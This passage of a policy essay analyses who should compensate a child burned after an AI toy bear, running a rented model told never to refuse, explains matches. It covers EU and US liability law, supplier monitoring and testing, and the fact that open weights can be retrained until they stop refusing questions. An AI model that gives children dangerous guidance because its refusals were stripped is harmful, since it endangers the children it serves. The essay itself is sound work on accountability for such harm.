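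For 5,000 bears, the expected harm is 80 cents per bear without the filter and 16 cents with it. If every toymaker paid the same fee, firms that fitted the filter would subsidise those that did not. The fund could charge less for toys that pass independent tests, but somebody would have to run those tests. A foreign seller that avoids the safety rules would probably avoid the fee too, so it would be easier to collect the fee from marketplaces or at customs.

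Public health insurance in Europe already covers some of the losses that a fund would cover. Suppose 150,000 euros of the burned child's loss is medical treatment that a German health insurer covers. The insurer takes over that part of the claim, and Article 5 of the Directive lets it sue the liable businesses. The child still has 250,000 euros of other losses, including later care and pain. If the Shenzhen firm's 50,000 euros is all the money available, German social insurance law lets the child collect before the insurer, but the child would still be 200,000 euros short.

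Article 8(5) may also leave out some families who receive no compensation. It refers to cases where no one "can be held liable under this Directive", and to liable businesses that are insolvent or no longer exist. If a German court gives judgment against a solvent Chinese manufacturer and a Chinese court refuses to enforce it, neither description fits, because the manufacturer has been held liable and can pay. A member state that sets up a scheme could interpret "held liable" generously or cover such families under a purely national programme, but the Directive does not require it to do either.

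## Whether the model supplier should pay when the device maker cannot

As the law stands, a model supplier pays for the child's burn if its own model was defective or if it was careless. It does not have to pay merely because its customer has no money. Suppose the model is sound, but the Shenzhen firm's system prompt tells it never to refuse a question. On route C, where the firm posts the bear from China, the family may get only the firm's 50,000 euros, although the supplier earned money from every answer the bear gave. The argument for making the supplier cover the other 350,000 euros has four premises:

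- The supplier can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.
- It can watch the device makers that use its model and cut off dangerous ones.
- It can spread the cost over all its customers through its prices.
- Nobody else with enough money is within the family's reach.

### The cheapest way to prevent the burn

The American scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that party pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent them. Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should look for this party instead of asking whether AI is tangible enough to be a product. Sharkey adds that developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, may be liable for a defective component even if they disclaim responsibility for what their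 customers make.

Suppose 200 toymakers rent the same model and each would have to spend 1,000 euros a year on a filter, or 200,000 euros in total. If the supplier could run one children's mode for 50,000 euros a year, that would be cheaper once more than 50 toymakers used it. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a company can change a design once, while its users would have to be careful all the time. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that suppliers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model".

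The main objection to making the supplier pay is that it does not know where its model will be used. An answer about matches that is dangerous in a toy is useful in a camping guide, so blocking it for everyone would make the model worse for adults. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes information gaps between the companies that provide models, build systems and deploy them. The paper is about AI agents, which act with little supervision. Talking toys have a similar gap, because the supplier knows how the model tends to fail while the toymaker knows that the user is a young child.

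Legal scholars disagree about how far the model supplier's duty should go. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule for all AI and would use negligence, product liability or strict liability depending on the setting. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for companies that develop foundation models. Under that rule, a careful supplier would owe nothing to a child injured by an AI toy, even if the toymaker could not pay.

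For toys, the supplier can close much of the information gap by asking each new customer whether children will use the product, and turning on the children's mode if they will. This fails if the toymaker lies. According to the LessWrong essay, designing against deliberate misuse is often inefficient because the misuser can adapt to each change. That seems a good reason to excuse a supplier if the toymaker deceived it, but not if it never asked whether children would use the product.

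Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The Court thought the equipment makers were often better placed to warn than the makers of the parts. But it limited the duty to equipment that required such parts, and a language model does not require a toy. The case was also about warnings under maritime law, so it only modestly supports making a supplier pay for a toymaker's design.

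### Watching device makers and cutting them off

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy shows how quickly a supplier can stop a toy, but OpenAI acted only after PIRG found the problem. Liability would give suppliers a reason to look for such problems themselves. Spier and Van Loo (2025) make a similar economic case for holding online platforms accountable when bad actors use them to cause harm, and argue that advances in AI make a better liability framework more important.

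Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that lawsuits can also bring out information about risks before regulators know what to require. She recalls that Google's lawyer expressed worry to the Supreme Court in 2023 about product liability claims, not defamation claims. The remark concerned a video platform, but it suggests that technology companies take the threat of product liability seriously.

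Monitoring every conversation would be expensive. If 5,000 toy bears each answer 20 questions a day, that is 36.5 million answers a year. Software that flagged one answer in 1,000 would leave 36,500 for people to review, which would take about 1,200 hours at two minutes each. A toymaker's fee of 500 euros a month for the model would not cover the reviewers' wages. The reviewers would also read what small children had told a toy in confidence.

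The supplier could instead test the toymaker's setup with invented questions. The bear's system prompt already reaches the supplier's servers, so the supplier could automatically ask the model 3,000 questions about fire under that prompt. This would very probably catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, without using a child's words. The test would bypass any filter on the Shenzhen firm's own server, so the supplier would need to ask the firm about its filters before suspending it. The test would also have to include long conversations, in which toys' filters tend to become less reliable. With those additions, testing would largely meet the objections about cost and privacy.

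### Spreading the cost through prices

Sharkey's essay on AI lists loss spreading among the traditional reasons for strict liability. A supplier with annual sales of 1 billion euros could cover the 350,000 euros that the Shenzhen firm cannot pay by raising its prices 0.035 percent. An importer of 5,000 bears would have to add 70 euros to the price of each one to recover the same sum from one year's sales.

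If the supplier raised its prices equally for all customers, careful firms would pay for careless ones, as they would under a flat fee for a compensation fund. If it charged by risk, it would have to determine which firms were careful, and a small toymaker with a good filter would pay the higher price if it could not prove the filter was good.

A supplier facing liability may find it simpler to refuse small toymakers altogether. ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank partly funded by technology companies, objected to liability for marketplaces because it predicted that many platforms would adopt "risk avoidance strategies" that made it harder to become a seller, leaving less competition and higher barriers for small vendors. Model suppliers could do the same, and Google's terms already banned apps for under-18s without any new liability rule. A refusal would protect children from careless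 toymakers but also shut out careful ones that lack the size or reputation to persuade a supplier. Asking toymakers for proof of insurance or independent test results would be fairer to careful small firms than a ban.

### Whether anybody else is within reach

Sharkey quotes the California Supreme Court's observation that a component's manufacturer may be "the only member of that enterprise reasonably available to the injured plaintiff". That could easily be true on route C. On the other routes, an importer, retailer or warehouse operator is usually closer to the sale and can keep the bear off the market. Sharkey's earlier *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022) applied the cheapest-cost-avoider argument to online platforms, including in cross-border sales, so her reasoning can support liability for a marketplace as well as for a model supplier.

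Consumer groups have mostly focused on marketplaces too. Consumer Reports' *Digital Marketplace Accountability and Safety* (2026) argues that US product liability and safety laws have not kept pace with online shopping. It reports that the CPSC sent platforms nearly 90,000 takedown notices in 2025. If model suppliers always paid what device makers could not, marketplaces would have less reason to check the products they list.

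Ability to pay is also a poor reason, on its own, to hold a company liable. The company that made the bear's speaker may be rich and easy to sue, but it could not have prevented the lesson on matches. A supplier's wealth matters only if the supplier could also have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. Even then, there is a good argument for making it pay last, after any importer, retailer, warehouse or marketplace that handled the bear.

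### Three kinds of supplier

How well the premises hold depends on the supplier.

| Premise | Large company with a remote model | Large company that released open weights | Small foreign firm with a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can prevent the harm cheaply | Yes, before and after the sale | Only before release | Perhaps, but it has few staff |
| It can watch and cut off toymakers | Yes | No | Yes |
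| It can spread the cost | Yes | Only through its other products | Hardly, with so few customers |
| It can pay when others cannot | Yes | Yes | No |

The argument for making the supplier pay is strongest when the supplier is a large company that runs the model remotely. If it knew that a toy bear was for children and ran no tests, it seems reasonable to ask it to cover what the toymaker cannot pay, even when the toymaker wrote the bad prompt.

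A company that released open weights can publish a safer version, but it cannot make a toymaker in Shenzhen install it. The toymaker can also retrain the old version until it stops refusing questions. Liability could still encourage the company to test better before release, which is a reason to make it pay for flaws that were in the original weights. That reason does not apply to changes the toymaker makes later.

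The small foreign firm, like the toymaker, may have too little money to pay for the harm. If it has assets of 30,000 euros, making it liable would raise the most the family could recover from 50,000 to 80,000 euros. Such a firm may also be reselling a larger company's model. If only the business that contracted with the toymaker were liable, the toymaker's owner or a large supplier could shield the supplier from liability by putting a shell company between it and the toymaker.

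A template for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026) addresses resellers by treating the developer of a frontier, or highly advanced, model as its manufacturer. According to the institute's summary, the developer loses that status only if somebody "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. The template would also allow joint and several liability along the chain and void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other businesses. If a state passed it and the bear's model was defective, the family could probably collect the whole loss from the supplier. The case would be much harder if the model was sound but the prompt was reckless. The institute's separate strict liability template applies only to catastrophic harm, so it would not cover burns to a single child.

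### Whether toymakers would switch to open-weight models

If suppliers of remote models had to pay for toymakers' mistakes and suppliers of open-weight models did not, toymakers would have a reason to switch to open-weight models. Suppose the remote model's supplier compensates the child and adds the expected harm to its price. If the Shenzhen firm uses a filter, the filter costs it 1,000 euros a year and the added charge 800, for a total of 1,800. If it downloads an open-weight model and omits the filter, it avoids both costs and has an expected liability of 500 euros a year. It would therefore switch unless running the downloaded model cost at least 1,300 euros a year more than renting the remote one. If it switched, the yearly chance of a burn would rise from 0.2 to 1 percent, and the family would again have only 50,000 euros to collect.

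No study appears to have measured whether liability rules affect which models toymakers choose. Two cases suggest that firms building on these models can change them quickly, though neither shows a company doing so to avoid liability. FoloToy's website named a ByteDance platform within weeks after OpenAI suspended the company, and Character Technologies replaced its own models with adapted open-weight ones to save money.

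Other businesses may have the opposite incentive. A German importer is liable for harm from the bear whichever model the bear uses, so it would prefer a solvent model supplier from which it could recover part of the loss. It could make the use of such a supplier a condition of its order. Route C has no importer to impose that condition.

Lawmakers could remove toymakers' incentive to switch to open-weight models by treating both kinds of supplier alike. But a company that gives its weights away earns nothing from each user to cover the risk of liability, so it might stop publishing them, which would hurt researchers and careful small firms. A narrower rule would make suppliers of open weights liable only for flaws present at release. Toymakers would still have some reason to switch, but less than under a complete exemption.

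### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside its draft of the new Product Liability Directive. The proposal would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, such as carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim sued. They could also have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. For this presumption, the victim would have had to establish a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, show that the breach had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult to prove the link between the fault and the output.

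The proposal would have changed little in the bear case. It would not have made a careful supplier pay because the toymaker could not. The family would still have had to prove that the supplier was careless. A bear's chat model is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The family would have had only some help in linking the carelessness to the answer about matches. That help would have mattered most against a supplier outside the Product Liability Directive, such as an exempt open-source developer.

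*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive such rules. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages".

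Holding the manufacturer liable does little good if it cannot pay. The Product Liability Directive already makes software developers liable for defects. An act on testing and development would cover harm from models that companies have not yet released, but the bear was already on sale when it hurt the child.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her argument has some force against new safety duties, since parts of the Act do not apply yet, but it does not address compensation, which the Act leaves to other laws. The disagreement also does not follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute includes Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

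Only the Commission can formally propose a new directive. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. A revival therefore looks unlikely for now.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's 2025 bill in the US Senate, would go further than the European proposal because it includes strict liability. The bill's backers argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and that AI should be no different (MLex, *US Senators Hawley, Durbin introduce bill to classify AI systems as products*, 2025). The family in the bear case can already sue the Shenzhen firm on that basis, but their claim is worth only 50,000 euros.

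The bill would considerably strengthen the family's case against the model supplier. It defines AI systems as products, which would end the argument over whether a remote model is a service. Section 101 of the U.S. Senate text would make a developer strictly liable if its system was unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. For a negligent-design claim, the family would have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the system's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not expressly require this for a strict liability claim.

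Section 201 would prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with the firms that deploy their systems. That could defeat the twelve-month caps in suppliers' terms. A claimant also has four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. This period does not run while the claimant is under 18, so a child burned at six could generally sue until 22.

The bill would not make the supplier liable in place of a toymaker that cannot pay, so a large supplier would not have to pay for the Shenzhen firm's reckless prompt. Under Section 302, however, the deployer can be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. An American company that ran a toy on a small foreign supplier's model could therefore have to pay for a defect in that model.

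The definition of a deployer is wide enough to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. On a literal reading, the child's parents are deployers and could be held liable in place of a missing developer. A court would surely try to avoid that result, but better drafting would prevent the problem.

If the supplier and the Shenzhen firm were both at fault, as developer and deployer, section 302 would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. The wording is awkward because joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss. If courts limited each party to its portion and found the supplier 30 percent responsible, the supplier would pay 120,000 euros. Even with the firm's 50,000 euros, the family would be 230,000 euros short.

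The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies* lists the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, among the bill's supporters. The group's members would bring many of the lawsuits. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Bexis (2025), on a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objected that the bill's findings appear to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet established liability. The bill would also apply to injuries from before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* describes as a possible due process and fairness problem.

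A tracker of U.S. Senate bills shows it still in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled.

### The hearing of 30 September and the bills on AI agents

On 30 September 2026, Senator Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that break into computer systems. He said of AI agents that "they're a product", so the people who make them recklessly should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the next day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation on civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents.

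That bill would not help the burned child, because it covers hacking, not a toy bear that explains matches. Even if lawmakers extended it to toys, the family would have to prove recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk and is harder to prove than carelessness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. His proposal would help the family more if it covered ordinary injuries and did not require proof of a defect in the model.

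Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing stressed competition with China. Some suppliers accept a limited form of liability. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would not cover talking toys.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A child who never signed the supplier's terms is a third party in the ordinary sense. But Wu describes the draft as dealing with harm caused by developers' agents, and a toy bear that only talks may not count as an agent.

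### Federal moves to override state law

An American family's claim against the model supplier comes from state law, which Congress can override, or pre-empt. If Congress abolished that claim without replacing it, the family could sue only the Shenzhen firm and the businesses that sold the bear.

In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the override would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would probably include the Future of Life Institute's template. Ordinary product liability law should survive because it applies to products in general, though a supplier could argue that a court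 judgment about how it designed its model has the same effect as a law on development.

The exact wording of a federal statute would affect whether the family could still bring an injury claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injury claims under state tort law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it allowed a claim over a boat propeller because the statute overrode only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved liability under judge-made law. A statute that expressly preserved injury claims would therefore protect the family much better than one that did not mention them.

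The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill that would give AI firms a duty of care and displace state AI laws. A federal duty would help the burned child only if injured people could sue over a breach. Senator Blackburn's draft includes liability provisions that follow the AI LEAD Act's, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes a package that pairs such liability with pre-emption of state AI rules. Under that package, a family could gain a federal strict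 liability claim but lose any stronger protection its state had passed. The AI LEAD Act itself would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states pass stronger protections.

A broad override by Congress could displace a good deal of state law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. Unless Congress passes an override, the family's rights against the supplier do not change.

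The AI LEAD Act will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and would then need to be reintroduced without Durbin, who is retiring. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them. In September, he preferred safety commitments signed by AI executives, which he called "morally binding". A burned child could not enforce those commitments in court.
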